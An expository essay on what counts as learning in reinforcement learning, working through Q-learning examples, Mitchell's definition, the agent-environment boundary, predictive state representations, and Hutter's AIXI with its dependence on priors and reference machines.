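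Sutton and Barto define the reinforcement learning problem as how to act well in an MDP that the agent does not fully know, and a reinforcement learning method as any effective way of solving such problems. Neither definition mentions learning, so the methods include dynamic programming, which calculates an optimal policy from a complete description of the MDP and needs no experience. They admit that this feels "a little unnatural".

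Sutton and Barto's opening chapter describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximise a reward signal, but it doesn't define "learning" itself. Their later remarks narrow the term down. They place learning in the methods that change a policy, and they set aside evolutionary methods, which try out many fixed policies and keep the best, because no individual policy learns while it interacts with the environment. They also distinguish learning from planning by the source of the experience, which is real in learning and simulated in planning. Together, these remarks suggest that learning means improving a policy through real experience, during the interaction.

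### Values and the Q-learning update

A reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, so the agent needs some way to give credit to earlier actions. Most of the methods in the textbook do this by estimating the values of actions, written q(s, a). If the policy followed after the action is optimal, the values are called q* and obey their own version of the Bellman equation:

q*(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ max q*(s′, a′)], summed over all s′ and r.

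The maximum is over the next actions a′, so an action's value is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the two-lever box, q* is 8 for pulling right and 7.4 for pulling left.

q* appears on both sides, but the equation has only one solution. Suppose that two tables of values both satisfied it, and that the largest gap between them was D. On the right-hand side the rewards are the same for both tables, and the values of the next actions differ by at most D, which the discount shrinks to γD. So no two entries on the left can differ by more than γD either. But the largest gap is D, which means that D is at most γD, and if γ is below 1 this is possible only when D is zero.

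To calculate the right-hand side, one needs p, and the agent doesn't have it. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, uses whatever has just happened instead. The agent keeps a table Q of estimates. After doing A in state S, receiving R and arriving in S′, it changes one entry:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)].

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which equals the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, minus the old estimate. The step size α is the share of this error that the agent corrects. The encyclopedia describes a similar rule from psychology, a 1972 model by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner that corrects a prediction by a share of its error. It also reports that the chemical dopamine seems to carry an error signal of this kind in the brain.

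An example with two rooms shows how the update works. Each episode starts in room 1, where "go" leads to room 2 and gives a reward of 0. In room 2, "press" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Both rooms also have a "wait" action, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is. The step size is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and all estimates start at 0. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties by tossing a coin.

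| | Estimate for "go" in room 1 | Estimate for "press" in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode "go" earns nothing and leads to a room where every estimate is still 0, so its own estimate stays at 0. "Press" then pays 1, and its estimate moves halfway from 0 to 1. In the second episode "go" leads to a room whose best action now has an estimate of 0.5. The discounted figure is 0.45, and the estimate for "go" moves halfway there, to 0.225. In the third, the figure to aim for is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and half of the remaining error brings the estimate to 0.45. The value of the press spreads backwards by one room per episode. (Waiting changes none of these numbers, because the agent only ever waits in a room where all the estimates are still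 0.)

The agent's behaviour improves faster than its estimates. At the start it chooses at random in both rooms, and its expected discounted return is 0.74. After one episode it presses as soon as it reaches room 2, which raises the return to 0.82. After two episodes it also goes to room 2 at once, and the return is 0.9, the maximum possible. The third episode halves the error in its estimate for "press" but does not change its behaviour.

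Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values, q*, with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

### Improvement with experience

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) contains the definition of learning that this view needs. KDnuggets' *A Concise Explanation of Learning Algorithms with the Mitchell Paradigm* (2018) quotes it and calls it well known and time-tested. A program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at the tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with E. For the agent in the two rooms, E is the episodes, T is getting through the rooms, and P is the expected discounted return, which rises from 0.74 to 0.82 to 0.9.

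This definition is not circular as long as "experience" means the history of actions, observations and rewards. If it meant "whatever a program learns from", the definition would use the term it defines. The definition also does not depend on reinforcement, since P can be any measure someone specifies, and the total reward is only one of them.

The word "with" is ambiguous, though. Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* also gives Mitchell's informal version, about programs that "automatically improve with experience". This could mean that performance improves because of the experience, or just while the experience accumulates. An agent that pulls left ten times and then right forever, whatever rewards it receives, improves only in the second sense. In the two-lever box, its expected reward per pull rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after the tenth pull.

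A wide enough T in Mitchell's definition rules this case out. Suppose T contains the original box and a mirror image in which left is the better lever, each equally likely. The fixed-schedule agent gets better in one box and worse in the other, so its average stays at 0.5. The counting agent, which keeps to the lever that has given a reward more often, rises from 0.5 to just under 0.8 in both.

A wider class of tasks doesn't help if the tasks themselves get easier. If the levers in every box gave rewards more often as the mechanism warmed up, even the coin-tosser would improve. Sutton and Barto's examples of improvement through experience include a gazelle calf that struggles to its feet minutes after birth and runs at 20 miles an hour half an hour later. But some of that improvement may come from steadier legs. To test for this, one can run a second copy of the agent for the same time in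 the same conditions, but replace the real feedback with random feedback. The coin-tosser would do equally well with random feedback, but the counting agent would do much worse. So the definition should require that the agent improves because of the feedback it receives.

Learning without improvement is harder to deal with. Suppose a Q-learning agent plays the two-lever box with all estimates starting at 0, never explores, and breaks ties by tossing a coin. Both estimates stay at 0 until the first payout, which comes from the left lever with probability 0.2. If it does, the estimate for left rises above 0 and stays there, while the estimate for right remains exactly 0, so the agent never pulls right again. Its expected reward per pull drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Its estimate for left ends up hovering around 2, the correct value of always pulling left, so the agent has learned something true from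 experience even though it now does worse than it did by tossing a coin.

In the other four cases out of five, the first reward comes from the right lever and the agent keeps pulling it. Averaged over both cases, its reward per pull rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Under Mitchell's definition, then, the agent learns if P is an average over many runs, but not if P comes from the unlucky run alone. An average seems the better choice, since otherwise a sound method would stop being a learning method whenever it had bad luck.

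Better estimates can go with lower rewards, even on average. Sutton and Barto compare two methods on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both methods take a random step about one time in ten to explore. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its random steps sometimes take it over. Sarsa updates its estimates with the action the agent takes next, including random steps. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Which method has learned better depends on whether we score the agents with or without their random steps.

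Other definitions handle these cases differently. Maclin's lecture notes, *Machine Learning*, list Mitchell's definition beside several others. Herbert Simon's 1983 definition also requires improvement, but the improvement must come from changes in the system. Another, which Maclin attributes to John McCarthy, makes learning the construction or modification of representations of experience. That would include both the unlucky agent with the left lever and a video camera. Mitchell's definition excludes the camera but requires naming a task and a measure, P, which seems reasonable. During its third episode in the two rooms, the agent learns if P is the accuracy of its estimates and doesn't if P is its return, so specifying P settles any disagreement about whether it learned.

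### Computing a policy from a known model

Someone who has the full description of the two rooms can use dynamic programming to find the best policy without entering them. They start with all values at 0 and repeatedly apply the Bellman equation to every action at once. The first pass gives "press" its true value of 1, the second gives "go" its true value of 0.9, and the third settles the values of waiting. After three episodes, Q-learning has only reached 0.45 for "go" and 0.875 for "press".

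Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, attributes the difference between dynamic programming and reinforcement learning mainly to information. Both solve the Bellman equation, but dynamic programming needs the transition and reward functions, while reinforcement learning needs only samples of what happened. Dynamic programming also updates every state and action in each pass, whereas a learner typically updates only the state and action it has just tried. The trade-off is that reinforcement learning has weaker guarantees. The error of dynamic programming shrinks by a constant factor with each pass, while sampling methods converge more slowly. In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally does at least as well as the sampled alternative where it is feasible.

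By Mitchell's definition, the person with the description has not learned how to get through the rooms, because they improved their policy by calculation and E is empty. This conclusion is reasonable and agrees with Sutton and Barto's distinction between planning and learning. It also means that a method can count as reinforcement learning in their sense without being a way of learning.

The distinction is hard to draw from the algorithm alone. Sutton and Barto describe an agent called Dyna-Q that applies the Q-learning update to each real step and records what happened in a simple model of the environment. Between real steps, it plans by picking remembered situations and applying the same update to what the model predicts. In a maze with 47 states, the agent took about 25 episodes to become close to optimal without planning, about five episodes with 5 planning updates per real step, and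 three episodes with 50.

By the amended definition, the Dyna-Q agent's extra improvement counts as learning. The agent improved by calculating between real steps, but it used a model built from its own experience, and the planning would have been useless if random feedback had replaced the real feedback. Planning is therefore part of how the agent learns. The person who was handed a description of the rooms only plans, because their information didn't come from their own experience.

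Planning can only use what is already in the model, as another of Sutton and Barto's mazes shows. After 3,000 steps, they opened a shortcut without closing the old path. The ordinary Dyna-Q agent never found the shortcut because its model didn't include it, and the more the agent planned, the less likely it was to explore. A version that got a bonus for retrying actions it had long neglected did find the shortcut.

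Programs that practise in a simulator are harder to classify as planning or learning. Sutton and Barto mention AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as a success for planning, since its model of the game came from the rules. But it improved by playing against itself, and most people would say that it learned. Whether it was planning or learning depends on whether the simulated games count as the agent's own calculations or as part of its environment.

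### The boundary between agent and environment

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors and a person's muscles and skeleton. It also includes the process that computes the reward, even when that process happens inside the same body as the agent, because it defines the agent's task. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. For example, someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

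The agent can influence its rewards through its actions, but it cannot change the function that turns states and actions into rewards. If the two-lever box had a third lever that always gave a reward of 1, the agent could get that reward at any time by pulling the lever, but only because the lever's reward was already part of the box's definition.

The rule is circular as a definition of the agent. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, the actions are whatever the agent can set at will, and the environment is everything else. Applying the rule therefore requires having already picked out an agent. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with driving. The driver's actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, the turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. The reader has to say whether there is any fundamental reason to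 prefer one of these, or whether the choice is free.

The chapter comes close to saying that the boundary can be chosen freely. It explains that selecting the states, actions and rewards for a particular task settles the boundary, and that a complicated robot may contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the situation another faces. So this circle resembles an equation with several solutions. The rule excludes some boundaries, since nobody can simply choose where a car ends up on an icy road, but it allows several others. Once someone has picked one, the rest of the model is well defined.

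The choice affects the mathematics as well as the wording. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts from programs that play old video games. The game produces a detailed picture, some code shrinks it, and a neural network estimates values from the smaller version. The shrinking code can be counted as part of the environment or part of the agent without changing how the program behaves. But q* is generally different, because it is a function of small pictures in the first case and of detailed pictures in the second.

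Whether the learner's estimates are correct can depend on which description we use. In a small example, two situations, A and B, are equally likely, and the only possible action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell A from B, and the only estimate available to it is 0.5 for both. If we treat this limitation as part of the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the learner is wrong by 0.5 every time. If we treat it as part of the environment, there is just one situation, whose reward is random with an average of 0.5, and the learner is exactly right.

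Jiang then applies a standard theorem that guarantees a minimum reward for the learner. With the blur in the environment, the theorem guarantees 0.5, which is what the learner gets. With the blur in the agent, it guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is below 0. The learner, its data and its actions are the same in both cases. Jiang's remedy is to require estimates to be right on average, over the situations and actions that the policies under consideration would produce, rather than in every situation. It must also be possible to find such an estimate by fitting the data. The guarantee is then 0.5 wherever the line between agent and environment is drawn.

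This result supports a definition of learning based on reward. If P is the reward collected, moving the shrinking code across the line does not affect whether the program improves. It can when P is the accuracy of the value estimates, as it does for the learner that cannot tell A from B.

Moving the agent's memory across the boundary between agent and environment is more serious. In 1952 Claude Shannon demonstrated a mechanical mouse called Theseus that found its way through a maze by trial and error. Sutton and Barto mention that the successful directions were recorded by magnets and relays under the maze floor. If the agent is the mouse alone, it never changed and the maze became easier, but if the agent includes the relays, it learned the maze.

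The rule about control doesn't help much here. The mouse could not set the relays at will, which puts them in the environment. But a Q-learning agent cannot set its table at will either, because a fixed formula updates it. Applied strictly, the rule would place the table outside the agent and leave inside only the part that looks up the highest number, so no Q-learning agent would ever change. In practice everyone treats the table as part of the learner, but this relies on an idea of what the learner is, which the rule does not supply.

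### What counts as the state

State is the other term whose definition might be circular. A state has to predict what follows, but in an MDP what follows is rewards and more states. If a state only had to predict the next state, the definition would be empty, because a state that always has the value "somewhere" perfectly predicts that its next value will be "somewhere". So the definition must require a state to predict something other than states.

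In their last chapter, Sutton and Barto use observations for this purpose, and they count the reward as part of each observation. A test is a possible sequence of future actions and observations, such as "pull right, paid, pull right, paid". Its probability after a given history is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. Two histories lead to the same state if every test has the same probability after both. This defines a state using actions, observations, histories and probabilities, without referring to states.

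A predictive state representation applies this idea by storing the probabilities of a few tests, called core tests, from which one can calculate the probability of any other test. In a POMDP, by contrast, the agent's belief is about hidden states that are never observed, and Sutton and Barto think this makes it difficult to learn.

In the coin-toss box, where a hidden coin decides which lever is good, one core test is enough. Let x be the probability that the next right pull pays. At the start x is 0.5. The probability that the next left pull pays is always 1 − x, because one lever pays with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. To update x, one more number is needed: the chance that of two right pulls, the first pays and the second does not. This is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if right is the good lever and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it is the bad one. So the chance that both pay is x − 0.16, and after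 a right pull that paid,

new x = (x − 0.16) / x.

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.68 and then about 0.76, the same figures Bayes' rule gives for the hidden coin. After a right pull that did not pay, the new x is 0.16 / (1 − x), which takes 0.5 down to 0.32. For left pulls, the two formulas are swapped. The calculation doesn't refer to a coin, and someone who had never heard of it could find the 0.16 by trying many such boxes and counting.

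So state has a non-circular definition, but that definition still depends on what counts as an action and an observation, and therefore on where the boundary lies. The encyclopedia calls the question of what the states and actions are "fundamental yet often overlooked", because AI researchers usually fix them in advance and cognitive scientists often take them for granted.

Whether a learner's policy changes also depends on the choice of state, as it did for the win-stay agent. If learning were defined as a change of policy, whether an agent had learned would depend on that choice too.

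Mitchell's definition avoids this problem. In the coin-toss box, an agent that pulls right when x is above 0.5 and left when it is below has an expected reward of 0.5 on the first pull and 0.68 on the second, approaching 0.8 with more pulls. These rewards are the same whether x belongs to the state or to the agent's private notes.

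## Hutter's universal agent: learning as updating beliefs about the environment

An agent in the coin-toss box does well because it starts with a complete list of possibilities (either the right lever is the good one or the left one is). Real problems rarely come with such a list. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent called AIXI, whose list contains every environment that a computer program could generate. No computer can run AIXI exactly. It is a theoretical model of how an agent should act if it knows only that some program could produce its environment and has unlimited time to calculate.

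AIXI works with histories, not states, so nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the past matter. Each percept contains an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add the reward channel because an agent has to find out what its goal is, and a designer can't assume that it understands language. The reward has the simplest possible meaning, which is how good the agent's present situation is. They compare this to training an animal with treats. The animal's goal is always more treats, but what it has to do for them can be almost anything. AIXI's goal is likewise always more reward, and it has to learn how its actions lead to reward.

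### Two hypotheses about the box

Suppose an agent faces the original two-lever box and considers only two hypotheses. One is the true box, in which the right lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the left with probability 0.2. The other swaps these probabilities. The agent gives each hypothesis ν a weight w(ν), the probability it assigns to ν being the real environment. The weights before any experience are the prior, here 0.5 each, and the weights after some history h are the posterior.

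To predict the next percept e after an action a, the agent averages the predictions of its hypotheses by weight. The result is called the mixture, ξ. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write it as

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a), summed over all hypotheses ν.

When the percept arrives, each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted that percept compared with the mixture:

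w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a).

The weight of the true box changes as follows if the agent pulls the right lever three times and it pays the first two times but not the third.

| Right pull | Result | Mixture's probability for that result | Weight of the true box afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | – | – | 0.5 |
| 1 | Paid | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Paid | 0.68 | 0.94 |
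| 3 | Did not pay | 0.24 | 0.8 |

The coin-toss box gave the same figures, although here nobody tossed a coin and the 0.5 describes only what the agent doesn't know.

Each payout from the right lever multiplies the odds on the true box by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. The reverse holds for the left lever. Since both levers are equally informative, the agent never needs to pull the worse-looking one to learn more. Its best policy is to pull whichever lever is more likely to pay out under its current weights, and to choose at random when the two are equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy has an expected return of about 7.3 in the true box, compared with 8 for an agent that knew which box it was in.

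### Every computable environment

AIXI applies the same two rules to a much longer list of environments. Legg and Hutter include only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. The set of all conceivable environments is too large to list, many of its members have no finite description, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn from. Environments that involve chance, including both versions of the box, are still on the list, because a program can output 0.5 as the probability of heads even though it cannot predict how a real coin will land.

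Other papers use a slightly larger class, in which some programs stop producing output partway through, so the probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, say that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but that nothing depends on this reading.

AIXI can't give infinitely many environments the same weight. It gives simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the first four numbers equally well, and people prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

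To measure simplicity, one chooses a particular universal computer, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on that machine. The prior weight is then

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth as much weight, but no environment on the list gets zero. Programs for the box and its mirror image differ only in which lever has the 0.8. Their lengths should be nearly equal, so giving the two hypotheses equal weight was a fair simplification.

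### The equation

AIXI is the agent that maximises its expected reward under this mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version that fits on one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum includes every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean the following:

- k is the present step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
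- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward at step k.
- U is the reference machine, and q is a program for it that plays the part of the environment. Given the actions, U running q prints the observations and rewards.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of that program.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Σ(oₖrₖ) adds up the cases for everything that the agent might perceive at step k.
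- max(aₘ) picks the best value that any action at step m can give, and arg max(aₖ) picks the action itself.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For one possible future, the last sum gives the total weight of the programs that would produce exactly that future and the past the agent has already seen. The square bracket gives the reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from step m, averaging over the environment's possible responses and choosing the agent's best action at each step, a procedure called expectimax. Chess programs do something similar, but they assume the opponent will make the best reply, whereas AIXI averages over the possible replies.

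Looking ahead can lead the agent to explore without a separate rule for exploring. Suppose the box has a third lever that always gives a reward of 0.55, and the agent still gives the two hypotheses equal weight. With one pull left, the agent should take the 0.55, since either of the old levers has an expected reward of only 0.5. With two pulls left, pulling the new lever twice gives 1.10. Pulling the right lever first gives 0.5 on average, but the result shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, so the better-looking old lever then has an expected reward of 0.68. The expected total is 1.18, so the agent tries the right lever first.

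The programs in Hutter's equation are deterministic, but they can still represent a lever that pays with probability 0.8, because Hutter treats a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic ones. Suppose the true box is a hundred equally weighted scripts, each of which fixes in advance what two right pulls will give. Both pulls pay in 64 of them. The mirror box has another hundred scripts, and both pulls pay in only 4. After two payouts, 68 scripts are left, and 64 of them belong to the true box, which gives it a probability of 94 per cent, as before. Updating weights therefore amounts to crossing out every script that doesn't match the observed payouts.

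*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, correcting Hutter's earlier description. If it were, a program could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settled on the right one, even though nobody could tell when it had settled. This is impossible partly because no such program can always determine whether two actions are exactly tied. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best can avoid the problem. Rough approximations of AIXI run on ordinary computers, and Hutter reports that one of them learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

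### Where the learning is

Hutter calls learning one of AIXI's two key elements, along with planning, but the equation has no separate part for it. At each step, the history gets longer and fewer programs can reproduce it. In Hutter's words, AIXI "effectively learns by eliminating" the programs that no longer fit. Learning is the resulting change in the posterior weights. Planning also takes future learning into account. In the box with three levers, the figure of 0.68 depends on the weights the agent would have after one pull, which it can calculate in advance.

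This suggests that we can define an agent as learning from a percept if the percept changes its posterior weights. This condition does not mention learning, improvement or reinforcement. Each weight is defined in terms of an earlier one, but the chain ends at the prior, just as the recursive definition of a power ends at m⁰ = 1. The definition also excludes some agents. An agent never learns if it has only one hypothesis, or if its hypotheses all give the same probability to whatever it perceives.

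Mitchell's definition, improvement through experience, gives different answers in some cases. In the true box, the first right pull fails to pay one time in five, and the weight of the true box then drops to 0.2. The agent has learned something from the pull but is now further from the truth. The pull still helps on average, raising the weight of the true box from 0.5 to 0.68. The two definitions differ more seriously over an agent that updates its weights correctly but tosses a coin to choose each lever. If we judge it by its weights, it learns as much about the box as the best agent does, because both levers are equally informative. But its rewards never improve, so it doesn't learn if we judge it by its return.

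We can judge learning by weights only if we know what the weights are. Hutter's equation defines AIXI as one fixed function of the history, so some people would deny that it learns at all. A lookup table could give the same actions without containing any weights.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter also judge agents purely from the outside. After collecting many informal definitions of intelligence, they summarise them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

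Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

E is the set of computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The limit on total reward replaces a discount factor, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid choosing because any fixed discount makes the agent short-sighted, and some task will always require planning further ahead. The weights are AIXI's prior weights, so AIXI has the highest possible score.

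The formula has no term for learning, and an agent that never learns still gets a score. But it is hard to score well without learning, as Legg and Hutter show with a series of agents. The chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one complicated environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its score is very low. A simple agent that keeps a table of which action has followed which observation, and with what reward, does better because it can exploit regularities in many environments. It fails when it is rewarded only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, but an agent that also records the previous step can handle that. Neither of these two agents looks far enough ahead to do well on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom always gives a small reward and climbing gives nothing until the slide down one step later. An agent that adds up its next two rewards will learn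 that climbing and then sliding is worth about five times as much as resting for those two steps.

So in this theory, success across many environments is evidence of learning rather than what learning consists of. Leike and Hutter's paper on priors shows that an agent can succeed without learning. Using a version of the measure with discounting, they construct an agent that stores AIXI's action for every possible history up to some length and afterwards repeats a single action forever. Because discounting makes later rewards count for very little, a long enough table brings the agent's score as close to AIXI's as one likes. The agent calculates no weights, because someone else worked out the actions and stored them in the table.

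Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes a related objection, that successful adaptation is a result of intelligence and not its definition. Chen notes that some viruses can infect several species and that tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, yet few people would call either intelligent. The examples do little damage to the formula itself, because a tardigrade's toughness would not help it in most of the environments in E. But the general point seems right, and Legg and Hutter partly accept it. They imagine a game in which a player wins a $10 note for each "yes" and loses it for each "no", except that anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round is shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" at the right moment and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that acting intelligently means doing what one could expect to work, given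 what one knows, and they try to capture this by averaging over environments.

### What the agent is sure to learn

If the true environment is on the agent's list with a weight above zero, a condition known as a grain of truth, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones as the history grows. The largest gap, over all future events and not just the next percept, between the mixture's probability and the true probability shrinks to zero. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the environment does not have to be an MDP or stay the same over time. The theorem goes back to work by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962.

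The true environment μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so the mixture always gives a history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. In the box, w(μ) is 0.5, so the true probability is at most twice the mixture's. For two rewarded right pulls, the true probability is 0.64 and the mixture's is 0.34, a ratio of about 1.9. If the mixture kept predicting worse than μ, this ratio would typically grow without limit, but it cannot go above 2. For AIXI the limit is 2 to the power K(μ). The bound on total prediction error is proportional to the logarithm of this limit, so AIXI makes fewer mistakes in simple environments.

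AIXI also learns the value of its own policy, in that the return it expects from following that policy converges to the true expected return. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats results of this kind as showing how an agent can learn this value in very general environments. But the guarantee covers only what the agent actually does, and does not ensure that it learns what other actions would have brought.

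### A prior that prevents learning

This gap can make the agent fail. Suppose an agent in the true two-lever box considers two hypotheses, the correct one and a frightening one. Under the frightening one, the left lever pays with probability 0.2, as it really does, but the first pull of the right lever pays nothing and stops both levers from ever paying again. The agent gives the frightening hypothesis a weight of 0.9 and the correct one 0.1.

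Always pulling left has an expected return of 2 under both hypotheses. Pulling right is worth 8 under the true hypothesis and 0 under the frightening one, for an average of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the agent pulls left. Both hypotheses gave the same probability to whatever happens next, so the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 and the agent keeps pulling left forever. It predicts the left lever's payouts perfectly and its estimate of its own policy's value is exact, but it collects only a quarter of the reward it could have had.

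If the weight of the frightening hypothesis had been 0.7, pulling right would have been worth 2.4, so the agent would have tried it at once. A single payout would then have ruled out the frightening hypothesis for good. The agent soon learns everything that matters if the weight starts below 0.75, and learns nothing if it starts above that.

Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to AIXI under what they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which a very short program describes an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from the policy. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to yield more than some small reward ε. The policy can be very poor. When predicting a series of bits, for example, AIXI may get only one in three right, which is worse than guessing.

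They also construct an indifference prior for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime. It comes from a machine on which every program begins with a string of random bits that determine, for each step of the agent's life, whether its actions are swapped. This is like tossing a coin before every pull to decide whether to exchange the levers. The agent therefore expects the same reward from every action, so every policy is optimal for it.

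Hutter had listed several senses in which AIXI is optimal, but these results undermine most of them. One was Pareto optimality, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every agent meets this condition if the list contains all computable environments, because for any agent some environments reward exactly its choices and punish all others. Pareto optimality is therefore empty, in the sense defined earlier, as a mark of a good agent. Another was AIXI's top score on the intelligence measure, which holds only if the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and on some machines doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

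Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, which means that in some of them it does not do as well as possible even in the long run. Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies mostly on its prior. It never learns about what it then fails to try, so the biases of the prior remain.

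### Circular or arbitrary?

The definition of AIXI is not circular, because one can describe a universal computer and measure the lengths of its programs without defining learning, reward or intelligence. The choice of machine determines the weights, how they change and, apart from ties, every action, but the theory doesn't specify which machine to use. Hutter wrote in 2012 that any reasonable machine will do, and that AIXI is complete, unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. In 2015, he and Leike called AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, since it depends on the choice of machine.

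The choice of universal machine matters little for prediction. Any universal machine can run the programs of any other with the help of a translation program, so changing the machine changes the complexity of everything by at most the length of the translator. A poor choice therefore causes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence outweighs it. No similar limit holds for actions, though people who work on AIXI had good reason to expect one. This is because an agent's beliefs affect what it tries and therefore what evidence it gets, while a predictor gets the same evidence whatever it believes.

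The obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify them by how easily machines can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Their figures also suggest that requiring a short translator would not exclude the dogmatic prior. If ε is 0.2, the dogmatic machine needs only about 3 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction must include a description of the policy, but that description is also short for a policy like "always left".

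The justification for choosing a particular machine is circular, because we need a machine to measure simplicity and a measure of simplicity to choose the machine. The definition of learning as a change in weights avoids this circularity, since it works for every machine. But the choice of machine can determine whether a given agent in a given box learns anything at all, as the frightening hypothesis showed.

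### More exploration

One reply is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration, and its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In the box with the frightening hypothesis, this agent would pick the true hypothesis one time in ten, so it would eventually pull right and discover its mistake.

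But if the frightening hypothesis is true, the same agent will also pull right sooner or later, and then no action will ever bring reward again. Every policy is then worth 0, so the agent is doing as well as any agent could and counts as asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter make the general criticism that an agent can meet the condition by falling into a trap, and that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. The cautious policy of always pulling left is optimal in only one of these two boxes, and an agent cannot safely find out which box it is in.

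### Predicting returns instead of environments

AIXI's hypotheses are about environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, whose hypotheses are only about returns. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for the return that will follow an action, but not for what the agent will observe along the way. AIQI weights and updates these hypotheses by the same rules as AIXI. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. AIQI is related to Q-learning, which also estimates the values of actions without building a model of the environment.

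Unlike AIXI, AIQI has to wait for returns to arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9, 99 per cent of a return's weight takes 44 steps to arrive. AIQI therefore counts only a fixed number of steps towards each return, and adds returns to its history at intervals long enough for all the rewards to have arrived.

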